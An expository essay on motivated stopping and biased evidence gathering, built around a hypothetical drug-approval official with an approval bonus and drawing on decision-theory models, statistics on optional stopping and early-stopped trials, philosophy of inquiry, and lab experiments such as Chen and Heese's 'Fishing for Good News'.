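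*r*(2*p* − 1 + Δ) = (1 − *p*)(2 − Δ).

Solving for *p* gives the belief at which she approves,

1 − *r*(1 + Δ)/(2(1 + *r*) − Δ).

On the other side, rejecting now is worth 1 − 2*p*, and proof that the drug works would be worth 2 + Δ more than a wrong rejection. She therefore rejects when her belief falls to

*r*/(2(1 + *r*) + Δ).

With *r* = 1 and no bonus, she approves at 0.75 and rejects at 0.25. A bonus of Δ = 0.5 lowers these thresholds to 4/7 (about 0.571) and about 0.222, which makes approval much easier to reach and rejection slightly harder.

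Suppose the prior is 0.5, so the starting odds are 1, and an official looks for proof that the drug fails. An official with no bonus stops at odds of 3 and misses about 33% of useless drugs. The official with the bonus stops at odds of 4/3 and misses 75%. Out of 100 drugs, of which 50 work, the first approves about 67 and the second about 87 or 88. Both approve all 50 that work, and the rest of their approvals are mistakes. Neither official misreads or hides evidence, but the second allows about a quarter as much time for proof of failure to turn up (0.29 units against 1.10).

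The bonus shortens her search in two ways. It makes a wrong approval less painful, so proof of failure is worth less to her. It also makes approval worth more, so she loses more by waiting. The first effect alone would lead her to approve at 0.714 and the second alone at 0.625, so most of the change comes from the second.

Stopping early is her best plan. If she starts with a belief of 0.5, it is worth 0.531 to her on average. Approving at once is worth 0.5, and searching until her belief reaches 0.75, as an unbiased official would, is worth only 0.444. She still searches a little because she might quickly find evidence that the drug is harmful, and approving a harmful drug would hurt her too.

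The bonus can also change what she looks for. With no bonus, the official looks for proof that a drug works when her prior is below 0.5, and for proof that it fails when her prior is above 0.5. With Δ = 0.5 and *r* = 1, that threshold falls to about 0.36. At the prior of 0.4 from the first section, 40 drugs in 100 work. The unbiased official looks for proof that a drug works and rejects it if she finds none, so she approves 20 drugs, all of which work. The biased official looks for proof that a drug fails and approves it if she finds none, so she approves 70, of which 30 are useless. At this prior, the bonus reverses her decision when she finds nothing, which matters more than a few months of extra searching would.

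These figures assume that the agency lets her finish and that searching takes her no effort. An official who expects to be interrupted may search differently, and any personal cost of searching makes her approve or reject sooner. At *r* = 1 and Δ = 0.5, a personal cost above 0.125 per unit of time would make her reject drugs earlier than an agency with no bonus and no such cost would want, even though she wants to approve them.

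### How much depends on impatience

A discount rate of 1 is high, because it means a payoff loses 63% of its value in the average time it takes to find proof. An official who discounts at 5% a year would have a rate of 1 only if the search took 20 years on average. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova assume *r* is at least 1 because the proof of their main theorem needs it. Below that, opposite-biased learning can come back. For an unbiased official at 0.5, it comes back as soon as *r* falls below 1, because at *r* = 1 she is indifferent between stopping at 0.75 and splitting her attention until proof arrives.

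Here is the same example, with a prior of 0.5, at four discount rates.

| *r* | No bonus: approves without proof at | No bonus: useless drugs missed | Δ = 0.5: approves without proof at | Δ = 0.5: useless drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | never | 0% | never | 0% |
| 0.5 | never | 0% | 0.70 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.571 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 50% | at once | 100% |

The bonus has no effect when both officials are patient enough to wait for proof, which happens when proof comes quickly enough. They agree about what to do once they know the truth, so they make the same decisions. When *r* is between about 0.38 and 1, the bonus can change whether an official waits for proof, as well as how soon they stop. An unbiased official with a moderate belief insists on proof, while one with Δ = 0.5 will act on silence.

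Impatience can sometimes prolong a search. Che and Mierendorff show that if mistakes cause large enough losses, a higher discount rate can make more searching worthwhile, because delay also postpones the loss.

### How much depends on proof

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Che and Mierendorff allow for false alarms, where a search sometimes finds "proof" of something untrue. As long as false alarms are rare enough that the official would still act on the first find, the three policies still apply, and sceptics and believers still differ in the same way. A find becomes less trustworthy the later it comes. Suppose a search for failure gives an alarm at rate 1 for useless drugs and 0.03 for working ones. If the alarm comes when she thinks the odds are even, there is still a 3% chance that the drug works. If it comes after she has reached odds of 9 to 1 that the drug works, the chance is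 21%. When false alarms are common, she may want to check a find before acting on it, and the best policy becomes much more complicated.

The model also assumes that both states are equally easy to prove. If one is much easier to prove, the official may never look for proof of the other, even when she is close to a decision and would otherwise look for it.

More basically, the model fits some kinds of evidence better than others. Che and Mierendorff think models of sudden proof suit criminal investigations or the search for a scientific breakthrough, while gradual models suit learning from a series of samples, "as in clinical trials". So their model describes our official when she is looking for a fatal side effect, but Wald's describes her better when she is reading trial results as they come in.

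In gradual models, evidence moves belief in small steps in both directions. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) proves that when there are only two possible states, the best rule is to stop when the logarithm of the odds is a fixed distance from zero, however long that takes. This assumes the agent knows how much is at stake. If she doesn't, a long stretch without a clear answer suggests that the two options are nearly equally good, which is a reason to stop looking while still undecided. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) works out how an agent should divide attention among several gradual sources that bear on different attributes.

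A biased official may stop testing before she has conclusive proof. In the earlier example, each trial costs 0.12 and the official starts with a 0.5 probability that the drug works. If she also gets a bonus of 0.5 for approving it, one pass is enough. It raises the probability to 0.8, where approving is worth 1.1 to her and further testing about 1.08. She therefore approves as soon as passes lead by one, but rejects only when failures lead by two. Without the bonus, she would wait for a lead of two in either direction. The bonus raises the share of useless drugs she approves from 6% to 24%.

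## Is it irrational to stop once the evidence favours what one wants?

The official with the bonus approves a drug after it passes one trial, but would have run another if it had failed. This is motivated stopping. If she follows Bayes' rule, it doesn't let her believe whatever she likes, because choosing when to stop doesn't guarantee that the results will convince her.

### How often can she reach the belief she wants?

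Suppose the official thinks a drug has a 0.3 chance of working and decides to keep gathering evidence until she puts that chance at 0.6 or more, however long it takes. If her prior is right, about 30 out of 100 such drugs work. Let *N* be the number that ever reach 0.6. If she follows Bayes' rule, at least about 60% of those *N* drugs work. So 0.6*N* can't be more than about 30, and *N* can't be more than about 50.

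The general proof is the same. Let *p* be the prior, *q* the belief she is hoping for, and *R* the chance that she ever reaches it. Whenever she does, the hypothesis is true with probability at least *q*, so the chance that she reaches *q* and the hypothesis is true is at least *qR*. That chance can't exceed *p*, the chance that the hypothesis is true at all. Therefore

*R* ≤ *p*/*q*.

The proof holds regardless of which sources she consults, how many, in what order, or why she stops. Some searches reach the limit exactly. Suppose she looks for proof that the drug fails, and finding none raises her odds that it works from 3/7 to 3/2. Then two-sevenths of the 70 useless drugs pass, which is 20, along with all 30 good ones, for a total of 50.

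By the same reasoning, the chance that a useless drug reaches the stopping belief is at most the starting odds divided by the stopping odds. That ratio was the exact chance of missing a useless drug in Che and Mierendorff's model, but here it is an upper limit for any search. An official who starts at even odds and is willing to test for ever has at most one chance in 19 of reaching a belief of 0.95 that a useless drug works.

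Statisticians call it "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" when someone can be sure, before gathering evidence, that it will lead her to the conclusion she wants. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave general conditions under which this is impossible. They also showed that the result depends on a technical assumption, which fails for some "improper" priors that spread belief evenly over an infinite range and so don't add up to one.

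Biased stopping leaves a Bayesian's beliefs accurate on average. In the earlier example with a discount rate of 1, the official with the bonus approved drugs without proof at a belief of 0.571, and about 57% of the drugs she approved this way worked. The harm came from acting on weak evidence, since an official without the bonus would not have approved without proof until her belief reached 0.75.

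All this assumes that her prior is correct. If she starts at 0.5 when only 30% of such drugs work, then after evidence that triples the odds she will believe 0.75 when she should believe 0.56. An agency that knows her prior can undo the error by dividing her odds by her prior odds and multiplying by its own prior odds. It can't do this if it hears only "approved".

### Tests that succeed if repeated

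Much of the evidence that reaches a health agency comes as significance tests, which don't have this protection. A result is "significant at the 5% level" if a drug with no effect would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. That limit applies to a single test at a planned time. Suppose the official instead tests after every equal-sized batch of patients and stops at the first significant result. A drug with no effect then has a 14% chance of producing a significant result within five tests, 19% within ten and 37% within a hundred, and it is certain to produce one eventually if she never gives up.

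The p/q bound doesn't stop her, because a significance level is not a probability that the drug works. The significance threshold is a fixed number of standard errors from zero, and the running average for a drug with no effect, measured in standard errors, fluctuates enough to eventually cross any such threshold. A Bayesian would find such a crossing less convincing the more data there were, because after thousands of patients a drug with a worthwhile effect should be far past the threshold.

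This is why statisticians have long argued about whether a reader needs to know why a study stopped. A reader who sees all the results and uses Bayes' rule doesn't, because six passes and four failures multiply the odds by 16 whether the official planned ten trials or stopped at ten because she liked the results. But the reason matters to a reader who relies on significance levels, because the plan determines how often a useless drug would be approved.

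However, a Bayesian reader is only safe if the report is complete. Suppose the official runs the small trial from the first section up to three times, stops at the first pass, and tells the agency only that the drug passed a trial. A working drug passes at least once in three attempts 99% of the time and a useless one 49% of the time, so a reported pass only doubles the odds that the drug works. An agency with a prior of 0.4 should therefore raise its probability to 0.58, but if it wrongly assumes there was only one trial, it will raise it to 0.73. If the official would have kept running trials until one passed, the announcement gives no evidence that the drug works, because she would eventually have made it about any drug.

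### Evidence misread

The bound also fails for an agent who misreads what she finds. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models someone who makes only one mistake: she sometimes takes a result that contradicts her current view as support for it, without knowing that she does so.

After seeing one pass, an official has a confidence of 0.8 in the drug. She gives the next trial a 68% chance of passing. If she misreads half of all failures as passes, the chance that she records a pass rises to 84%. A recorded pass raises her confidence to 0.94 and a recorded failure lowers it to 0.5, so her confidence after the next trial will average 0.87. It would average 0.8 if she read the results correctly, and the increase comes entirely from her misreading.

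Whether more evidence can rescue her depends on how often she misreads. Let θ be the chance that a result points the right way and *m* the chance that she misreads an unwelcome one. When she holds the wrong view, she perceives support for it with probability (1 − θ) + *m*θ. If this is above one half, that is, if

*m* > 1 − 1/(2θ),

each new result pushes her further into error on average, and she may never come back. With θ = 0.75 the cut-off is one third. At *m* = 0.5, Rabin and Schrag calculate that someone who starts undecided and sees unlimited evidence ends up certain of the wrong answer about 13% of the time. With weaker evidence, θ = 0.6, it is 34%.

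A wrong prior makes this much worse. There is nearly an 80% chance that the official never overturns her first opinion if she starts out 60% confident in the wrong answer, the evidence is right only 55% of the time, and she misreads a third of contrary results. An honest learner would eventually outgrow belief bias, but even a modest tendency to misread can make it permanent.

Rabin and Schrag distinguish misreading evidence to fit one's beliefs from ignoring further evidence once convinced, which can be sensible when attention takes effort. Such misreading usually makes people overconfident, but Rabin and Schrag found that a person who has only recently changed her mind is probably not confident enough, because she had been misreading evidence for her new view as evidence against it.

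They use a small investment example to show how misreading evidence affects delegation. A principal can keep her money safe or have an agent invest it in one of two risky projects, one of which pays off while the other loses everything. Evidence is free, so the agent studies until he is certain and then invests all the money. With θ = 0.75 and *m* = 0.5, he picks the right project 87% of the time. Unless that project returns more than about 1.16 for each unit invested, a principal who cares only about the average return would rather he had never studied the evidence. This result depends on the agent making the investment himself. If he reported his belief instead, and she knew how prone he was to misreading, she could discount it.

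### Trials stopped early for benefit

Early stopping can exaggerate results even when nobody misreads the evidence or wants a particular outcome. If an official stops testing as soon as passes outnumber failures, the observed pass rate will always be above half, even for a useless drug whose true rate is 20%. Her odds that the drug works have correctly gone up by a factor of four, but anyone who takes the observed pass rate as an estimate of the true one will be far too hopeful.

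Clinical trials that end early because the treatment seems to be working have the same problem. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 such trials with 424 others that addressed the same 63 questions and did not stop early. The relative risk, which is the risk of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the early-stopped trials as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the ordinary trials showed that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the early-stopped ones would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the ordinary trials did not show a statistically significant benefit.

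The size of the gap depended mostly on how many outcome events (deaths, heart attacks or whatever the trial was counting) had occurred before the trial stopped. The ratio was 0.37 with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 with 200 to 500, and 0.88 with more than 500. About three-quarters of the early-stopped trials had a stopping rule fixed in advance, but this made no significant difference once Bassler and colleagues allowed for the number of events. Such a rule prevents investigators from stopping on a whim, but it still stops the trial when the estimated benefit is high. Readers often lack the information to correct for this, because 52% of the early-stopped trials did not report how many interim analyses were planned.

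Several statisticians thought the comparison was badly flawed. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that a trial's own results decide which group it falls into. They likened the method to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the fact and then finding that the treatment works. In a letter published alongside theirs, Goodman, Wittes and Donald Berry added that bias is a property of a procedure, not of the high results it sometimes produces. An average of all the trials on a question should include those that stopped early, because leaving them out would also create bias.

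The critics seem right about the 0.71, because trials sorted partly by their results would differ even if every investigator had behaved perfectly. But Bassler and colleagues had also compared the early-stopped trials with the average of all trials, early-stopped ones included, and the ratio was still 0.85. They argued in reply that even this average is probably too favourable, because journals prefer positive results and a celebrated early success discourages further trials. Among the critics, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that early-stopped trials overestimate the benefit of treatment. They said that statisticians have standard corrections for this, which trial reports use too rarely, and objected mainly to the suggestion that investigators should therefore keep patients on a treatment that looks inferior.

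Both sides agree that an agency judging one early-stopped trial should shrink the reported effect towards what similar drugs usually achieve. A Bayesian with a sensible prior does this automatically.

### Is the fault in the belief or in the inquiry?

An official can therefore hold an accurate belief and still have served the agency badly. Philosophers disagree about whether she has been irrational, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are judging her belief or the way she gathered evidence.

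On one view, a belief is rational if it fits the evidence the person has, however she got it. Kelly defends something close to this in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. He starts from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who showed 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Each side became more convinced of its view. One explanation would be a kind of dogmatism Saul Kripke described, in which someone who believes the death penalty deters murder concludes that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading and so can be ignored. Kelly rejects this reasoning because it makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives, which shouldn't matter. If two equally reliable experts contradict each other, a dogmatist ends up agreeing with whichever she heard first.

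Kelly thinks people mostly examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and so find real flaws in it. Someone who discovers that a study is defective is right to discount it, even if she would have missed the defect had she liked the conclusion. On Kelly's account her belief can be justified, because it fits what she now knows.

This permits less than it seems to, because she may know which results she scrutinised. Suppose a quarter of trials have a hidden flaw that makes their result a coin toss, and the official audits every failure but no passes. She is right to throw out a failure that turns out to be flawed. But an unaudited pass should multiply her odds by only about 2.6, while a failure that survived the audit still divides them by four. If she has one of each, her probability should fall from 0.4 to about 0.31. If she treats them as cancelling out, she ignores the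 fact that she audited only the failure.

Others would say that the official is at fault even if her belief fits her evidence, because she ought to have had more evidence. The standard example is the shipowner in W. K. Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, who stifles his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe it is safe, and sends it to sea. Clifford blamed him for the belief itself. Recent philosophers of inquiry tend to hold that believing and inquiring have separate rules. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, discusses cases in which someone already knows something and should still check it. An official might know that a dose is right and still have a duty to reread the label. Falbo, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, proposes that inquiring into a question is impermissible if it is rational to be sure that doing so won't improve one's position on it. That rule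 would let the official keep testing well past the point where she stopped, but it would not require her to.

Whether the official was required to continue depends on what further evidence was worth, and to whom. I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, judged by the decider's own beliefs and preferences. She can still do what she would have done without the evidence, and if some result would change her mind, she expects to gain from looking. The proof assumes that she follows Bayes' rule, so it does not assure a principal that more evidence will help an official who misreads it.

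Good's result does not show that the biased official was irrational to stop. In the first section's example, a free trial was useful to the agency but had no value to her, so she did not act against her own interests by skipping it. Her fault, if she has one, is that she was deciding for the agency but used her own payoffs to judge when she knew enough. A shopper who stops looking when she finds a coat she likes does the same thing but wrongs nobody, because she is choosing for herself.

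If she would pay *not* to see a free result, she has some other reason. She may expect to misread it, she may be concerned about how other people who see it will react, or she may care about the belief for its own sake.

### Can one deliberately slant one's own evidence?

In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow considers someone who wants, for its own sake, to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. This person might try talking only to his friends. Similarly, Derek Parfit had suggested that a person trying to believe in God might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow argues that neither method can work for someone who knows what he is doing and responds rationally to what he finds.

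His reason is that knowing how evidence was selected changes what it supports. A juror who has heard only the prosecution expects the case to be damning. If it is only as damning as she expected, it should hardly change her view, and if it is weaker, she should lean towards innocence.

The effect can be large. Suppose a manufacturer runs the small trial three times and sends the official only the passes, and she receives one. Taken alone, a pass would raise her confidence in the drug from 0.4 to 0.73. But she knows that the other two trials failed, so the single pass is strong evidence against the drug and should cut her original odds by a factor of four, to a probability of 0.14.

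Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if one can expect it, on average, to raise the support for that claim. He concludes that intentionally biased inquiry is impossible, leaving aside tricks such as arranging to forget how one got the evidence. Following Kelly, he allows that stopping can still be motivated. Someone who cares only about having support of at least 0.9 can inquire until she reaches it and then stop, which improves her chances of reaching that level without biasing the inquiry. If she starts from a prior of 0.3, her chances of reaching it are at most one in three.

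On this view, the slant is harmless to a person who knows about it and corrects for it. It harms people who don't know about it, including anyone to whom she passes on the evidence without explaining how she gathered it. It also harms people who know about it but fail to correct for it, and the experiments on choosing between biased advisers suggest that there are many of them.

Salow's argument relies on the principle that a person's evidence always settles what her evidence is, which some philosophers reject. Kevin Dorst has argued that when evidence is ambiguous, a rational person can predict which way her beliefs will move. Suppose someone has to judge whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If she finds a word, she knows that it can. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is none or she has missed it, so she may reasonably lower her confidence only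 a little. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the orthodox Bayesian view. Much depends on how well the person knows her own abilities. If she knows that half the strings have a solution and that she finds half of those, failure should lower her confidence from 0.5 to one third, and her confidence averaged over success and failure stays at 0.5. If she has no idea of her success rate, it is much less clear how far her confidence should fall.

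*From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* offers a different defence of one-sided reading. It argues that where misinformation is common, keeping to like-minded sources may be a person's best protection against deception. That is plausible for a reader who can't tell good outlets from bad, but it is a weak defence of an official whose job is to find out which trials to trust.

### Refusing to stop

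An agent who wants a particular answer can also refuse to stop. Yudkowsky, in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, observes that someone with a hidden motive to reject the current best option has a motive to ask for more evidence, just as someone with a hidden motive to accept it has a motive to end the search. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and a consultant for tobacco firms, who insisted that nobody had shown smoking to cause lung cancer. Fisher may have judged the evidence on its merits, but this kind of bias is hard to catch because few people like to argue against further research.

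The biased official already does a little of this, because her bonus makes her slightly slower to reject a drug. The effect is small because she also loses from delay. It could be much larger if she wanted delay, as she might if the drug were already on sale and the question were whether to withdraw it. Every extra month of study would then leave the drug on the market, so she could keep it there without ever showing that it should stay, as long as the study continued.

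The p/q bound also applies to continuing to gather evidence. An official whose belief has fallen to 0.2 has at most a one-in-three chance of ever getting back to 0.6, and if she does, her belief should be 0.6.

Yudkowsky suggests suspecting motivated stopping when someone reaches a comfortable conclusion and leaves plenty of quick, cheap evidence unexamined, and motivated continuation when the evidence leans against what she wants and she calls for more that is expensive and far off. These signs fit the mathematics of stopping quite well, since an agent who cared only about the right answer would take the cheap evidence and might do without the expensive evidence. But they don't prove bias. The unbiased official who stopped at 0.94 also turned down another trial, and she was right to, because it would have cost more than it was worth.

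### When trying again is sensible

Jehiel and Steiner (2019), in *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, show that rerunning a test only after an unwelcome result can be the best policy for someone who can remember only the last result, even though it sounds like cheating.

Suppose the official thinks a drug has a 0.7 chance of working, wants only to be right, and forgets each trial as soon as she runs another. If she acts on the first result, she is right 80% of the time. If the first trial fails, which is a surprise, she does better by repeating it. A second failure doesn't change her decision. A pass leads her to approve the drug, and she is then more likely to be right than if she had rejected it, because one pass and one failure cancel out and leave the chance that it works at 0.7. After a pass she does worse by repeating the trial, because a failure would then lead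 her to reject a drug that she should approve.

She shouldn't repeat every failure, or she would end up approving everything. By Jehiel and Steiner's formulas, she should approve after any pass, and after a failure she should reject about 48% of the time and otherwise start again. Out of 100 drugs, she then approves about 62 of the 70 that work, up from 56, and about 10 of the 30 that are useless, up from 6, so she is right 82% of the time. Under this policy, she is indifferent between rejecting and starting again after a failure. Her slow decisions are less accurate than her quick ones. A long delay means that she has seen repeated failures, which are more common with useless drugs, and she is wrong about useless drugs more often.

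Her remembered pass is weaker evidence than an ordinary one. It multiplies her odds by about 2.6 instead of 4, because she might have discarded a failure before getting it. If she forgets her policy as well as her results, she will be overconfident.

The gain is only two points, and it disappears if repeating a trial costs her more than about a fifth of what a right answer is worth. It also requires each trial to be an independent draw. If the test has a systematic fault, or she is rerunning the same argument in her head, the second attempt will tend to repeat the mistakes of the first. The bonus also encourages retesting. With Δ = 0.5 she would repeat failed trials more often and approve about 14 of the 30 useless drugs, so an onlooker who sees her retesting can't tell whether the cause is a poor memory or a wish to approve. Poor memory doesn't excuse an official who has written records,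 because she can combine all the results, and keeping only the last one discards evidence.

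## Do people gather evidence this way when they want an outcome?

An onlooker can't tell why an official repeats a failed trial, but experimenters can separate the possible causes. They can randomly choose who gains from a conclusion, give everyone the same prior and make the evidence free. If those who stand to gain still stop gathering evidence at different points from those who don't, the gain must be the reason. The best-known early experiments did only part of this.

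### Welcome and unwelcome verdicts

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported three experiments in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In the first, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, and expected to work closely with the one they chose. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was less intelligent than to decide that he was more intelligent. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert wrote in a newspaper column, excerpted by Decision Science News, that when participants disliked the student, they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a ...".

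In the other two experiments, participants put saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip was plain paper and never changed colour, but some participants believed a change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they were deficient. Those for whom no change meant a deficiency took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the test, and rated it less accurate.

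Prior beliefs could produce much of this apparent motivated stopping. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that when patients seek second opinions, the unwelcome diagnosis is usually also unlikely. Suppose one person in 20 has a deficiency, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm to 5% of healthy people. Someone with a bad result has about a 49% chance of being deficient, while someone with a good result is more than 99% likely to be healthy. Repeating the test is sensible after the bad result and nearly pointless after the good one, even for a person who has no preference. The first experiment has a similar weakness, because participants may have assumed that unpleasant people tend to be less clever.

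### A factory one hopes to be in

Gesiarz and colleagues designed a game in which the answer players wanted was no more likely than the other. They recruited 84 Americans online, and each played 80 rounds. In every round, televisions and telephones passed along a conveyor belt, and the player had to say which of two factories had produced them. One factory made 60% televisions and the other made 60% telephones, and each was equally likely to be the source. Players could watch for as long as they liked. They gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one.

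Each player had also "invested" in one kind of factory. They gained points when a round took place in that kind and lost points when it took place in the other, whatever they answered. So they had a reason to hope for that kind, but not to say they were in it unless they thought so.

They still reported being in the factory they hoped for too often, in 53.7% of rounds. They mistook 31% of the unwanted factories for wanted ones, but only 25% of the wanted factories for unwanted ones. They also needed to watch fewer items, and a less lopsided mix of them, before giving the welcome answer. The effect is small, but so were the stakes, since 100 points were worth one cent. Priors and the cost of watching can't explain the effect, because they were the same for both factories.

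Players might have leaned towards the answer they wanted before seeing any evidence, or given more weight to the items that supported it. To separate the two, Gesiarz and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps a running tally of the evidence, which fluctuates, and answers when it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. An early lean moves the tally's starting point closer to the wanted answer. This matters most in quick decisions, and later evidence can correct it. Giving more weight to supporting items biases the drift, which pushes the tally towards the wanted answer for as long as the person watches, so more evidence does not remove the bias.

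They fitted six versions of the model and scored each on how well it matched the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better.

| What the wish can change | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28,695 |
| Starting point | 28,534 |
| Drift, by a fixed amount | 28,521 |
| Starting point, and drift by a fixed amount | 28,459 |
| Drift, by an amount that depends on how lopsided the items are | 28,670 |
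| Starting point, and drift by an amount that depends on how lopsided the items are | 28,522 |

The fourth version fits best, so the data support both explanations, though not equally. The head start was tiny. The average player started at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint, and 62% of players leaned towards the wanted answer. The drift was faster in the wanted factory for 87% of players.

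A fixed push could come from players giving welcome items extra weight or from a steady pull towards the wanted answer that has nothing to do with the items, and one can't tell from the fits which it is. Suppose a player counts each welcome item as 1.1 and each unwelcome one as 1. If she is in the factory she hopes for and six items out of ten point to it, her tally favours the truth by 6.6 − 4 = 2.6. If she is in the other factory and six items out of ten point to that, her tally favours the truth by 6 − 4.4 = 1.6, so the gap between the two cases is 1. When eight items out of ten point to the truth, the tallies are 6.8 and 5.8, and the gap is still 1. A steady pull would leave the same gap.

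The head start is also ambiguous. In this model, starting nearer to one boundary is the same as needing less evidence to reach it and more to reach the other. A player with a hopeful prior would therefore look identical to a player with a lower stopping threshold for good news, just as the official with belief bias looked identical to the official with a bonus.

Gesiarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 people and got the same pattern, but a later study from the same laboratory supports only part of it. In *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021) gave the same game to 83 people, 40 of whom expected to give a speech in front of judges afterwards. The 43 who did not expect a speech correctly identified 80% of the wanted factories and 72% of the unwanted ones, and their drift was again faster in the wanted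 factory. But they had no head start, and they watched about as many items before a welcome answer as before an unwelcome one. Among those expecting the speech, the bias disappeared. The faster drift in the wanted factory therefore looks like the more reliable finding, and the evidence that people in this game stop sooner when the answer is welcome is mixed.

### Money for oneself, a loss for someone else

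In the factory game, players' wishes could change only their beliefs, whereas the biased official also gains from what she does. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) studied people in her position, using 496 participants, mostly students, at a laboratory in Bonn.

Each participant chose between two options, *x* and *y*, without knowing which would cost another participant €4 and which would cost nobody anything. There was a 35% chance that *x* was the harmless option. For 250 randomly selected participants, choosing *x* also paid €1.25, whether or not it was harmless. The other 246 gained nothing from either option and served as a comparison group.

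Before choosing, participants could draw as many balls as they liked from a box, for free. If *x* was harmless, 60 of the 100 balls were white and 40 were black. If not, 40 were white and 60 were black. A white ball therefore multiplied the odds that *x* was harmless by 1.5, and a black ball divided them by 1.5. The computer displayed the correct probability after every draw, so participants were unlikely to misread the evidence. A hundred draws took about 30 seconds and would have made the answer nearly certain.

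Chen and Heese required 161 of the participants to draw at least one ball. If the first ball was white, which was good news for anyone who wanted the money, 21% of those with money at stake stopped drawing, compared with 3% of the comparison group. If it was black, 7% of those with money at stake stopped, compared with 12% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pattern is clearer over the whole search. When black balls outnumbered white ones, people with money at stake were 25% less likely than the comparison group to stop after any given draw (*p* = 0.02). When white balls outnumbered black ones, they were 15% more likely to stop, and the change between the two situations was also significant (*p* = 0.03). Chen and Heese call this "fishing for good news". The estimates come from a model that lets the underlying rate of stopping vary with sex, reasoning ability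 and generosity. A simpler model without this allowance gives smaller effects that are not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.09 and 0.14), though Chen and Heese found that its assumptions did not hold.

The money caused the difference, since the prior, the evidence and the effort of drawing were the same for everyone. It is less clear what people wanted. Chen and Heese think they wanted to feel that they were doing no harm, and so cared about their own beliefs as well as about the other person. But someone who cared only about money and the actual harm would behave similarly if she found drawing balls slightly tedious, just as the official with the bonus did when each trial had a cost. Participants must have been somewhat reluctant to keep drawing, or willing to settle for less than certainty, because the comparison group had no money to protect and still drew a median of only five balls.

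### How a longer search can make up for a shorter one

People with money at stake chose the harmful option 32% of the time, compared with 27% for the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). With groups of this size, the data are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer harmful choices to about 13 points more, so the experiment does not show that the money was harmless. Chen and Heese argued in their 2021 draft that fishing for good news might improve social welfare and was more common among more intelligent people. The 2026 abstract claims only that there is no evidence of worse outcomes.

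Even so, it is surprising that the gap was not larger, because the money also led some people to choose *x* against the evidence. Of the 224 people with money at stake who drew at least one ball, 37 chose *x* after seeing more black balls than white, compared with 4 of the 234 in the comparison group.

Chen and Heese's explanation assumes an agent who is satisfied with being sure enough. Suppose the official starts with a 0.4 probability that a drug works, evidence is free and arrives in small steps, and she is satisfied once she is 80% sure her decision is right. With no bonus, she approves at 0.8 and rejects at 0.2, so she is wrong one time in five.

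Now suppose she gets a bonus for approving. If her belief that the drug works has fallen to 0.2, rejecting means losing the bonus. More evidence might raise her belief enough for her to approve with a clear conscience, and if it doesn't, she rejects as she would have anyway and feels no worse. So if the evidence stays unfavorable, she keeps looking until she is practically certain that the drug fails. If her belief has risen to 0.75, however, more evidence could lead her to reject and lose the bonus, and at best would make her conscience slightly clearer. If she approves at that point, her chance of getting from 0.4 to 0.75 is 0.4/0.75, or 53%, the most the *p*/*q* bound allows.

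The table shows what happens to 100 drugs, 40 of which work. The last column is for an official with the same bonus but a weaker conscience, who approves at 0.6.

| | No bonus | Bonus, approves at 0.75 | Bonus, approves at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved | 33 | 53 | 67 |
| Useless drugs approved | 7 | 13 | 27 |
| Working drugs rejected | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 13 | 27 |

At 0.75 the bonus reduces the total number of mistakes. She approves more useless drugs because she stops sooner after good news, but she no longer rejects any working ones because after bad news she doesn't stop until she is sure. In this example the bonus helps overall if she requires a belief above two-thirds before approving.

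The improvement depends on three conditions that a health agency might not meet. First, searching longer after bad news must be almost no burden to the official. In Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova's model, where waiting made the official worse off, the bonus only moved her rejection point from 0.25 to 0.22. Second, the unbiased official must have been stopping well short of certainty, since otherwise there are no mistakes to remove. Third, both kinds of mistake must be equally bad, as they were in the experiment, where each cost the other person €4. An agency that worries mainly about useless drugs reaching patients would see twice as many of them approved.

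The experiment left plenty of room for improvement. Someone who picked *y* without drawing any balls would have caused harm 35% of the time, not much more than the comparison group's 27%.

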